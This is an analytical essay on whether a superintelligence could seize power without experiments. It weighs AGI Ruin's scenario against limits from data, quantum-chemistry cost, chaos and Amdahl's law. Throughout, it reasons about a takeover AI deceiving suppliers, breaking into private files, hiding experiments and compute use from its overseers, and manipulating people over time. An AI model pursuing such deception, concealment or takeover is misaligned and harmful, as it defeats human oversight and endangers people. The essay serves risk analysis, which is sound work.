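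Einstein's method worked because one short set of equations governs all gravity and astronomers had measured its effects very precisely. Nobody expects a short equation for how a new drug affects the liver, because that depends on thousands of kinds of molecule and on differences between patients. Most of the relevant quantities are not in any existing data. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could sometimes build a device that works whichever hypothesis turns out to be true. They give the example of early GPS satellites, which they say carried one clock corrected for relativity and one without the correction. That is sensible for one uncertainty with two possible answers, but with ten such uncertainties the device would have to work for 1,024 combinations.

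### AlphaFold and its archive

Protein folding is the best modern test of how much can be worked out from existing data. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. For about fifty years, nobody could reliably predict a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. In a blind contest in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the test proteins to within about the width of an atom.

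This supports Yudkowsky in one important way. The data were public, and other research groups had worked on them for years, but DeepMind got much more out of them with a better method. It did so without simulating the physics of folding, which would have taken far too much computing. A stronger mind might get similar results from other existing data.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on protein structures that had taken half a century to collect. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by the time of the training. Scientists worked these out by methods such as firing X-rays at crystals or imaging frozen samples with electron microscopes, and a single difficult protein could take years. AlphaFold 2 also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, because two distant parts of a chain that tend to change together over the course of evolution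 probably touch when the chain folds. Evolution thus provided evidence that scientists did not have to produce by experiment, and AlphaFold 2 does worse on proteins that have few known relatives.

Newer models also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs, but less reliably. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested four of them, including AlphaFold 3, by altering the pocket of a protein so that its usual partner should no longer have fitted. The models often put the partner in the pocket anyway. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues found in the same year that such models are less accurate when the protein and drug are unlike anything in their training data. Both results suggest that the models rely heavily on resemblance to known cases. They also have trouble with proteins that switch between shapes and with the effects of small mutations. Better methods may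 fix some of these faults, but somebody designing a new molecular machine would work mainly with unfamiliar cases.

### Where the records are rich and where they are thin

Progress in mathematics and software requires few new observations, and the physics of everyday matter is already in textbooks. The shapes of ordinary proteins are now mostly predictable. People have also written a great deal about how they think, argue and make mistakes, so an AI could learn a lot about manipulating people in general without running experiments.

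Drug development and materials science are in between. Chemists have measured very large numbers of compounds, but they publish successes more often than failures, and results from different laboratories are often hard to compare. An AI that broke into companies' private files would have more data, including records of drugs that failed. Even those records would provide little information about a compound unlike any the companies had tried.

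Existing data contain almost nothing on some questions. Nobody has built the diamond-like nanomachines described in *AGI Ruin*, so there are no records of which designs worked and which failed. Nobody has seen how a completely new weapon performs against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Some facts about the present are also missing, such as where a particular submarine is or which officer would refuse an order. Yudkowsky's own account of the limits covers these cases, since data give no information about a quantity they aren't correlated with. A superintelligence could estimate the odds better than anyone else, but to find the submarine it would need a sensor, a spy or a stolen message.

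## What can simulation replace, and where does it fail?

The laws that govern ordinary matter are already in textbooks, so a superintelligence might try to calculate facts that nobody has recorded. An accurate simulation of a new material or machine would replace a physical trial, so the superintelligence would not need to order materials or risk anyone noticing a failure. Engineers already rely on simulation for some things but cannot for others, partly because knowing a law is different from knowing what follows from it. For example, the rules of chess are short and fully known, but nobody has worked out whether White can force a win.

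### The cost of solving the equation

Almost everything about how atoms bond follows from the Schrödinger equation, ĤΨ = EΨ. Ψ is the wavefunction, which describes the electrons, and E is their total energy. Ĥ is the sum of terms for the electrons' kinetic energy, their attraction to the atomic nuclei and the repulsion between every pair of them. The repulsion makes the equation hard to solve, because the electrons can't be solved for one at a time.

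The wavefunction assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. If space is divided into a grid of ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers. Two electrons take a million, because each position of the first can be combined with each position of the second, and N electrons take 10³ᴺ. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, together have 28 electrons and so take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

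Chemists therefore use approximations. The most common is density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point. On the same grid this takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that DFT is exact in principle but contains one term, the exchange-correlation functional, whose form nobody knows. Researchers have proposed hundreds of approximations to this term, and they often choose between them by comparing the results with experiments.

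Coupled cluster theory is more accurate but takes much more computation. It starts by assuming that each electron responds only to the average of the others, then adds corrections for electrons that shift together in pairs, triples and larger groups. It would be exact if it included every group. The version chemists treat as standard handles pairs fully and triples approximately, and the computation it requires grows as the seventh power of the size of the system.

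| Method | Growth in cost | Cost of doubling the size | Cost of a tenfold size | What a million times more computing buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple DFT | N³ | 8 times | 1,000 times | A system 100 times larger |
| GW (a correction to DFT) | N⁴ | 16 times | 10,000 times | A system about 32 times larger |
| Standard coupled cluster | N⁷ | 128 times | 10 million times | A system about 7 times larger |
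| Full wavefunction on the grid above | 10³ᴺ | 10⁸⁴ times, starting from salt | 10⁷⁵⁶ times, starting from salt | Two more electrons |

The last column matters most for a superintelligence because it shows how little an AI would gain by seizing more computers if it kept using the same methods.

### titotal's argument from band gaps

titotal works on calculations of this kind, and followed the reply about the webcam with an argument about their limits. Its main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a solid cannot have. The gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the gap of an unfamiliar material to within 1%.

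Suppose a 128-core computer needs one minute for a simple DFT calculation on 100 electrons. Ignoring constant factors, the same method takes about 16 hours for 1,000 electrons and two years for 10,000. GW, which accounts better for how electrons screen one another's charge, takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, two years for 1,000 and 19,000 years for 10,000.

Waiting would not guarantee an accurate answer, because the methods are approximate. In the 2006 comparison that titotal uses, simple DFT often got the band gap wrong by a factor of two. The best version of GW was much more accurate, but it was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal concludes that no current method can reliably predict the band gap of an arbitrary material to within 1%.

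Newer results agree. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of GW against measured band gaps. The most accurate method had an average error of about 0.3 electronvolts, which is more than a quarter of the band gap of silicon. The calculations used several million processor-hours, even though the group limited its most demanding methods to crystals with six or fewer atoms in the repeating unit. Some of the accuracy was also luck. For diamond, the calculated gap of 5.64 electronvolts is close to the measured 5.5 only because two errors nearly cancel.

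However, the best calculations were accurate enough to expose mistakes in the experimental record. For beryllium selenide, the reference band gap was 5.5 electronvolts and the calculation gave 3.98. A later X-ray experiment had found 3.8, and Großmann and colleagues argue that the experiment behind the reference value had measured a different gap in the same material. DFT is also improving. *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, titotal's report from a conference in the field, mentions a group whose specially designed functional had an average error of 0.07 electronvolts, though the best methods can still be wrong by 10% or more on some materials.

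Even an exact solution would describe only an ideal crystal. Predicting how well a real block of silicon conducts also requires knowing which impurities it contains and in what amounts, since a few foreign atoms per million can change its conductivity by a factor of thousands. No calculation can supply those amounts, because they depend on how the block was made.

titotal then applies all this to the takeover scenario in *AGI Ruin*, asking which of its steps an AI could get right with almost no experiments. titotal thinks deceiving the suppliers is easy, because the AI only has to pass for a person in a few messages. Designing the first molecular machine looks much harder, since it requires predicting how new molecules will interact with one another and with electrical signals, so one uncertain model would rest on another. titotal puts the chance that at least one step is impossible to calculate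 in practice at more than 99%.

That number is a guess, as titotal says of the judgements behind it, and the band-gap example supports only part of it. Nobody needs to calculate the band gap of an ordinary semiconductor, because it is in a table. Engineers built transistors decades before anyone could compute a band gap well, by measuring the properties they needed and designing around them. The example is therefore strongest for materials that nobody has made. It also shows only that 1% accuracy is out of reach, which doesn't matter for a machine that tolerates errors of 20%.

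titotal's conclusion is also more modest than the 99% suggests. An AI could still do experiments, or choose a different plan. But experiments would slow it down and might expose it, so titotal suggests watching for them. The computing could itself attract attention, since engineers may ask why a system is spending half its resources on modelling proteins.

### Potentials learned from simulations

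Most molecular simulations need only the forces between atoms, which determine how each atom moves next, and don't have to track the electrons. Older formulas for these forces were fast but crude. Since about 2020, researchers have increasingly used machine-learned potentials, which are neural networks trained on many DFT calculations to predict the energy and forces for any arrangement of atoms.

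*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of more than 140 million DFT calculations, covering 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms, which took billions of processor-hours. A company does these calculations once, and other people can then run the trained model with little compute. titotal calls potentials trained on such data the one area where machine learning is well established in the field, and quotes a review's statement that studies that once required a supercomputer can now run on a laptop. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) also describes these potentials as having moved from "promising" to "practically useful", but lists reliable estimates of the model's own uncertainty among the things a universal version still needs.

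A potential trained on density functional theory (DFT) inherits the errors of DFT, as Luise and colleagues point out, and often adds its own. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) compared six such potentials with laboratory measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Two failed on more than 85% of the minerals, while two others completed every simulation. Even the best had density errors above the 2–3% that practical work allows. Two newer potentials with far more training data still had errors of 5.3% and 6.9%.

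Mannan and colleagues also had values from DFT itself for ten of the minerals. The learned models' average error for density was 5.2%, against 2.5% for DFT. Their error for calcite's resistance to shearing was 189%, against 2% for DFT. Predicting stiffness requires knowing how forces change as the atoms shift, and a model can learn the forces well without learning how they change. The errors were also larger for pairs of atoms that were rare in the training data, and AlphaFold has a similar weakness with unfamiliar proteins. The mineral simulations sometimes failed without warning, even when their first steps looked accurate.

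Training on data more accurate than DFT partly solves the problem of inherited errors. According to the review that titotal quotes, a few hundred accurate calculations are enough to build a potential for a molecule such as aspirin that nearly matches coupled cluster. Those calculations are practical only for small systems, so the model still has to extrapolate to large ones. Combining existing datasets is also difficult, partly because, according to *UMA* (2025), a paper on a family of universal potentials, they differ in the type and quality of DFT they use.

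Even fast simulations struggle to cover long processes. The simulations in *UniFFBench* advanced by a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, at each step, and the final part of each run covered 50 picoseconds, or 50,000 steps. At that rate, a process that takes a millisecond needs a trillion steps. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so extra computers help only up to a point. Methods exist for skipping the uneventful stretches, but they work best when researchers already know roughly what will happen.

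### Where simulation has replaced most trials

Robots now often learn in simulation. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described Swift, an autonomous racing drone that won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. Swift practiced almost entirely in a simulator, where crashes do no damage and training runs much faster than real time. The team also recorded short flights of the real drone and used them to correct the simulator. Other groups train walking robots on thousands of simulated copies at once, varying the friction, weight and motor strength so that the real robot resembles one of the variations.

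Aircraft designers have also replaced some physical tests with simulation. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, around 1980, and 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. It still had to build and break real parts. In 2009, a test on a 787 airframe revealed a weakness where the wing meets the body that Boeing's computer models had not predicted, and the company postponed the first flight to reinforce it. Designers cannot simulate every eddy of air around an airliner, so they use approximate models of turbulence tuned to wind-tunnel data. These work well for cruising flight but much less well near a stall, when the air separates from the wing.

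In drug development, by contrast, chemists use simulation to choose candidates, but about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials still fail. New materials are difficult too. According to titotal, Google DeepMind used machine learning and density functional theory (DFT) to list 2.2 million crystals that ought to be stable. A prediction of stability does not show chemists how to make a crystal. An automated laboratory claimed to have made 43 new materials, but another research team later concluded that none of them was new.

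Simulation has succeeded with systems such as drones and wings, whose behavior follows equations that a computer can solve quickly at the scale that matters, without tracking individual electrons. Designers can measure the important quantities, such as weight and motor strength. They can also check the simulator against many past trials, and they mostly stay within the range of those trials. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies heavily on simulation to maintain its stockpile, but it can draw on data from more than 1,000 earlier tests.

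Robots have a further advantage, because their sensors let them correct errors as they go. If the simulator is slightly wrong about friction, a drone drifts and then steers back. A drug can't adjust this way once a patient has swallowed it. Simulation should therefore help an AI a great deal with flying a drone swarm, and much less with designing a new drug. A superintelligence might build better simulators than ours, but it would need real-world measurements to know whether they were better.

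Simulation can save many trials even when it isn't accurate enough to replace them all. Suppose one candidate material in 1,000 would work, and a simulation keeps 90% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, it would keep 90 good ones and 4,995 bad ones, so the designer would have to test about 57 candidates on average to find one that worked, instead of 1,000. The designer still couldn't expect to succeed on the first try, but might need only one round of testing if all 57 could be tested together. Laboratories can often do that with small samples of a chemical, but it would be expensive with aircraft engines.

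### Choosing designs that are easy to predict

The most natural reply to titotal is that an engineer can choose the problem. A designer needs to find only one material whose properties can be predicted, which is much easier than predicting the band gap of an arbitrary material. Bridge builders use steel of known strength and make the structure stronger than it has to be. Computer chips use transistors as switches, so small variations between them rarely matter, and engineers can simulate a chip with billions of parts before anyone makes it.

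This also works at the scale of molecules. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded a long strand of DNA into shapes such as stars and smiling faces by adding about 200 short strands to hold it in place. He could plan the shapes because DNA follows simple pairing rules. A superintelligence could presumably find many more molecules that behave this predictably, and avoid the rest. *the alphafold moment for materials is not any time soon* similarly argues that proteins have convenient properties that most materials lack, such as a structure largely determined by the amino acid sequence. By contrast, two pieces of steel with the same ingredients can differ greatly in hardness, depending on how fast they cooled.

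But predictable parts can limit performance. DNA shapes are soft and fall apart in heat or in the wrong solution, so they would make poor engines or armour. A designer who needs extreme performance may have to use less predictable materials. Using many new parts also makes failure more likely. If a machine has 100 new parts, each with an independent 99% chance of working as calculated, the machine has about a 37% chance of working the first time. Spare parts and wide safety margins can raise that figure, and a superintelligence would know to use them, but they help less if all the calculations share the same mistaken assumption. Even a perfectly predictable device has to work in surroundings that its designer did not choose.

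### Better algorithms

The other main reply is that better methods may exist. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. The FeMo-cofactor is a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms in the enzyme that lets some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Its electrons can arrange themselves in so many ways that some researchers thought ordinary computers could not simulate it, and it became a standard target for quantum computers, which use quantum effects to do certain calculations faster.

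Zhai and colleagues noticed that although the cluster has 78,750 basic electron arrangements, each of the important ones is fairly simple. The hard part was finding the one with the lowest energy. They ranked the arrangements with methods that need little computing, then applied coupled cluster and a second, independent method to the best few. The two methods agreed, and the group estimates that its answer is correct to about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of chemical accuracy. An earlier attempt had an error of around 63 kilocalories per mole. The more computationally demanding of the two methods took about 2.8 million processor-hours, which a university group can obtain.

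The result covers a simplified model of the cluster at rest. Its accuracy depends on extrapolations without a formal theory behind them, and explaining how the enzyme makes ammonia would take much more work. Still, the scaling of older methods was a poor guide to what was possible, and the improvement came from thinking about the problem, which is what a superintelligence would do best.

AI may also improve DFT itself. Microsoft's Skala, the functional that Luise and colleagues describe, learned from about 400,000 highly accurate energy differences. It takes roughly as much computation as simple DFT, and its average error on a broad set of chemical problems is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with a goal of 1. Reaction rates depend exponentially on energy, so an error of 1 in a reaction's energy barrier makes the predicted rate at room temperature wrong by a factor of about five, and an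 error of 2.8 makes it wrong by a factor of more than 100. The benchmark also leaves out most of the chemistry of metals such as iron. DeepMind's earlier functional failed on such metals, giving no answer for about 30% of the materials in one test, according to titotal. By August 2026 programmers had connected Skala to CP2K, a widely used simulation program. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026), which describes that work, still calls the functional DFT's "principal uncontrolled approximation", meaning that users have no setting they can turn up to be sure of shrinking the error.

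### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory studies how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. titotal often uses the word "incomputable", which in that field means no algorithm could solve the problem, however long it ran. The problems in this section are at worst intractable, meaning that every known method takes too long on large cases.

In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that an efficient way to calculate the exact functional in density functional theory (DFT) for every possible system would also solve a class of problems that most experts think are too hard even for quantum computers. Unless those experts are wrong, even a superintelligence will never have a fast and exact method for all of chemistry.

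However, this result concerns the hardest cases, so we can infer little from it about any particular molecule. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is also intractable in general as far as anyone knows, yet in 2006 William Cook and colleagues published a provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Natural proteins may also be easy cases of folding, since a protein that could not fold reliably would have been little use to the organism. Likewise, calculating salt's band gap from all 10⁸⁴ numbers in its wavefunction is hopeless, but another method might be feasible.

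Nearly everyone in the field believes that ordinary computers need exponential time to simulate quantum systems, but nobody has proved it. Quantum computers could get around part of this difficulty, but the three professors on a panel that titotal attended did not expect them to be useful in materials science soon, and one expected no effect in his lifetime. An AI whose secret plan required a large quantum computer would first have to get someone to build it.

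## Do chaotic systems limit what a superintelligence can plan?

In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so prediction fails after a limited time even if the laws are simple and computing power is unlimited. A better algorithm can speed up the calculation, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. If a plan for taking power depended on such a system, greater intelligence might not help much with that part of the plan, and some writers conclude that there are limits on what any mind could do.

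### Why better measurement buys so little

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles at a steady rate. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some size that the user cannot tolerate, so the useful time is

T = doubling time × log₂(tolerable error ÷ starting error)

If a forecast's error doubles every day and starts at a thousandth of the tolerable size, the forecast stays usable for about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurement adds 3.3 days, although each may be far harder to achieve than the last. A forecast for 100 days would need a starting error about 10³⁰ times smaller than the tolerable one.

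Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, worked through an example from pinball in 2023. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible. If the ball hits a disk slightly off the intended spot, the curved surface sends it in a slightly different direction. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5 in this case.

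Heninger starts with an error in the ball's position the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which grows fivefold with each bounce. The error is about 0.04 mm after eight bounces and 1 mm after ten. After twelve it is 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² metres, or 2.4 cm, so a ball aimed at the centre of a disk might miss it completely. A player who could place the ball only to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Atomic precision is a million times finer, but it would add fewer than nine bounces to that total.

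The uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics would allow someone to measure the position of an 80-gram steel ball about ten million times more finely than the size of an atom. Heninger treats the size of an atom as a hard limit set by that principle, which is too strict for the ball. Heat and vibration would prevent the finer measurement in practice, but even that precision would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces.

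### Does unpredictability put a ceiling on skill?

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude from calculations like this one that approximate knowledge of the present does not give even approximate knowledge of a chaotic future. They are answering Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that a vast enough intellect, knowing every force and position, could see the future as clearly as the past. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, leave a superintelligence no room to beat people because people already play perfectly. Others leave little room because they are too hard for anyone, and Heninger and Johnson put many long-range predictions in that group. They accept that intelligence would still be useful in a chaotic world, but expect diminishing returns.

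The pinball essay goes further and claims that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Its own account of professional pinball contradicts this. Good players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and shoot it up a ramp that returns it to the flipper. They score very highly without predicting twelve bounces because they keep the ball out of the part of the table where it would bounce that many times. The calculation limits how far ahead anyone can predict the ball's path, but it does not establish a limit on the score.

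The general argument from chaos has the same gap. People already live among chaotic systems and have built cities, armies and spacecraft, so chaos alone can't prevent a mind from becoming powerful. Anyone arguing that it would stop a superintelligence would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. Heninger and Johnson do not claim this, and they think a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

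### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Forecasters can usefully predict the weather outside the tropics about ten days ahead. The idea that they could never get much beyond two weeks dates from the 1960s. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen et al., 2024) traces this idea to an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days, and treats it as a hypothesis rather than a universal limit.

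In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a stronger argument for a fixed limit on prediction. Air moves in patterns of every size, from gusts to continental storms, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from patterns 500 km across to patterns 1,000 km across, two and a half days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, and half as long at each smaller size. The total, 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, never reaches ten days, no matter how precise the first measurement is. Each extra digit of precision therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, whereas in pinball each digit adds the same number of predictable bounces.

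Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite simulations in which the limit came a little later. In one, cutting today's starting errors tenfold extended useful forecasts to about 15 days. In others, nearly identical simulated atmospheres took 17 days to diverge fully outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

Their own forecasts stayed useful for much longer. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with what had actually happened, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the mismatch, and repeated this many times. The adjusted starting conditions cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases run with greater numerical precision, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept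 some detectable skill for 33 days.

However, this method uses later weather to choose the starting conditions, which a real forecaster could not do. The longest runs used 32 days of it. Vonich and Hakim present the result as evidence that such starting conditions exist, and say that nobody yet knows how to find them in real time. Their grid was also too coarse to show individual thunderstorms.

The adjusted starting conditions may not have been closer to the truth. They cut the four-day error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, so some of the adjustment was probably making up for GraphCast's own faults. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted the model instead. A correction about 0.25% of the model's size also cut the ten-day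 error by 86%. If two quite different changes fit the known weather equally well, we can't tell from the fit which was right. The two researchers now say they are less sure that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit, because they may partly have fitted the quirks of weather they already knew.

AI models are also a flawed test of Lorenz's argument. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that such models lack the very rapid growth of tiny errors, which they attribute to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. The official Pangu-Weather model that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time behaved more like a physics-based simulation, with tiny errors growing quickly, and was useful for only two days. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found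 in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* a similar problem with small errors in four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts.

A long forecast from GraphCast therefore can't settle whether small errors spoil long forecasts of the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched real weather, which would be surprising if small errors always spread to larger scales as fast as Lorenz thought. That is a fair point, but their later doubts about overfitting weaken it. For now, two to three weeks is a reasonable guess for how far ahead anyone could know a particular day's weather, and a month would be optimistic.

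Some past claims about what is impossible in weather forecasting have been wrong, though. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an estimate that forecasting from past records alone would take 10³⁰ years of data. AI models now do it well with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and copy what came next, but neural networks use a more efficient method.

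### Steering instead of predicting

The pinball error reaches 2.4 cm only if nobody touches the ball. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm after each bounce and nudge it back on course with a magnet. Each bounce would turn the remaining 0.1 mm error into about 0.5 mm, and the player would then correct it, so the error would not grow further however many times the ball bounced. This player's measurements would be a million times coarser than the ones in Heninger's example.

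Sensitivity to small changes can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, because a small push has a large effect later. NASA used this in the 1980s to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet. Its engineers combined small engine burns with repeated passes by the Moon, in a region where tiny differences in speed lead to very different orbits.

To steer a chaotic system, a controller has to observe it and act on it before the error grows too large. Thinking ten thousand times faster than a person doesn't help if the controller's cameras and motors are too slow. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of controlling the weather by seeding clouds, which would require changing the inputs every day to keep up with the growing uncertainty. Cloud seeding would also take far more aircraft and material than forecasting does.

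A planner can also rely on averages. A casino can predict a year's profit quite well even though it can't predict one spin of a roulette wheel. Averages can also be forecast for the weather beyond two weeks. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) built an AI model that forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere and leaves out the fine detail. They report that it matched the leading physics-based system overall and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. Such a forecast could help somebody decide when to move an army, though it can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day.

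A planner cannot always rely on averages either. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems change their statistics unpredictably, and that others can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start.

Often the simplest solution is a plan that doesn't depend on the unpredictable details. A general who brings three times as many trucks as the operation needs doesn't have to know which ones will break down. This takes extra resources, so it suits an AI that already has plenty better than one still hiding on rented computers.

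### Which steps of conversion does chaos constrain?

Chaos matters little for design. The molecules in a liquid collide chaotically, but chemists can still predict its temperature and pressure because they need only averages. Simulating molecules is hard mostly because the calculations take a lot of computing power and are not always accurate. Chaos also matters little in manufacturing, since factories use sensors and controllers to correct small errors before they grow. It matters more when a plan has to work outside controlled settings, where weather, crowds and enemies affect the outcome.

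Allied planners of the 1944 Normandy landings needed a low tide near dawn and a moonlit night. Astronomers could predict these conditions years ahead, and only a few days in early June met them. The planners couldn't know the weather until almost the last moment. General Eisenhower postponed the invasion from 5 June by a day because of a storm, then went ahead when forecasters expected a short break in it. He needed a forecast of only a day or two because his forces could wait. A superintelligence with a strong army could plan in the same way, and could revise its orders much faster than a human staff.

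Chaos is a bigger problem for an AI that has to win in one secret strike, as the one in *AGI Ruin* does. It would have little chance to correct a mistake after releasing its machines, so its plan would have to depend on things that are true almost everywhere, such as the fact that people breathe. Such a plan could work, but one that left time for correction would tolerate more mistakes, though it would also be slower and easier to notice. Chaos therefore makes a quick, secret victory harder, but it doesn't protect people from an AI that can take its time.

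The difference between predicting and steering is even clearer in politics. AI Impacts describes a story in which a remark by an AI slightly changes a listener's tone of voice and sets off a long chain of events ending in factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because some step in the chain would depend on something chaotic. That seems right, since chaotic activity in groups of neurons can make their detailed behaviour unpredictable in under a second, so even a perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original.

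But few manipulators work like that. A con artist watches the victim's face and changes the story when it isn't working, much as a player nudges a pinball after every bounce. People also have habits, debts and loyalties that last for years, even if their neurons are unpredictable from one second to the next. Chaos is therefore a stronger argument against finding one perfect remark than against manipulating someone through a long friendship. AI Impacts does think chaos makes people harder to manipulate than many fear, but it suggests checking how well the most effective human brainwashing works, which it had not done.

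The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that intelligence matters less in jobs with long horizons. As AI Impacts reports, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists scored higher on cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that a human leader with AI advisers might match an AI leader. The data are weak evidence for this, since voters and company boards also choose people for charm, contacts and ambition. AI Impacts thinks extra intelligence probably brings smaller gains over long horizons, but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

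No planner could predict the winner of a close election years ahead. In 2000, 537 votes in Florida decided the American presidency. An AI whose plan needed a particular candidate to win would have been gambling. It could have cultivated both candidates instead, but that would have meant dealing with twice as many people, any of whom might reveal the plan.

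## How much faster could laboratory research go?

When an AI can neither look up an answer nor calculate it, somebody has to run an experiment, and many experiments take a long time however well they are designed. Bacteria need hours to grow, a ceramic may need a day in a furnace, and a patient may take months to show whether a drug is working. A superintelligence could think while it waited, but how much it sped up a project overall would depend on how much of the project is spent waiting and how much of that waiting it could avoid.

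### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic, which people now call Amdahl's law, applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest does not. If a fraction p of the time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

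Suppose a research project takes a year, of which 70% is thinking and 30% is waiting for physical results. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as the researchers would finish in 112 days. One that thought infinitely fast would still spend 110 days waiting for results, so the project would go about 3.3 times as fast as before (1 ÷ 0.3).

If the AI could also cut the waiting tenfold, the maximum speedup would rise to 33 times and the project would take 11 days. But some of the waiting may be impossible to shorten. If a tenth of it took as long as before and the rest shrank tenfold, the maximum speedup would be about 17.5 times. That tenth, only 3% of the original year, would then account for more than half of the remaining time.

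The 70:30 split is only an illustration, and real figures are scarce. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers control over the internet. The company claims that AI cut the time to produce publishable data from three months to 24 hours, a 90-fold gain. Its average time to publication fell only from 1.96 years to one year.

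Amdahl's law assumes that nobody can reorganise the job. Economists often use a more flexible formula, in which a plentiful input can partly replace a scarce one:

pace = [a·Kʳ + (1 − a)·Lʳ]¹ᐟʳ

Here K is equipment, L is thinking, a is the weight of equipment in the work, and r measures how easily thinking can replace equipment. If r is below zero, unlimited thinking with fixed equipment can raise the pace only to a¹ᐟʳ times its starting level. When r is −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, so equipment with a weight of 30% again gives a ceiling of 3.3. One estimate of r for American manufacturing is −0.4, which would raise the ceiling to 20. An r of −0.2 would raise it to about 410.

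*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies this formula to AI research, where the scarce input is computing power. It gives several reasons to distrust the low ceilings. The factory estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they account for extra workers but not smarter ones. Firms also learn over time to use whatever they have plenty of. A reader added that the formula would predict that a company with just one slow programmer could become at most a few times faster, however many superintelligences it added, which is plainly wrong.

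Those are good reasons not to trust any particular ceiling. However, one of the essay's best arguments for fast AI research is that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same computers. Laboratories can do something similar by using smaller samples, but a better algorithm can't make a given strain of yeast divide faster.

### Ways to avoid waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the basic point. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the store and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, most of which is now spent in the store. But they think a civilisation of geniuses running at 10,000 times our speed would notice that it was mostly waiting for experiments and would work on reducing the wait, and they suggest several ways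 to do so.

The cheapest way to speed up laboratory research is to think harder about old results. This takes no laboratory equipment, but it works only where somebody has already measured something relevant.

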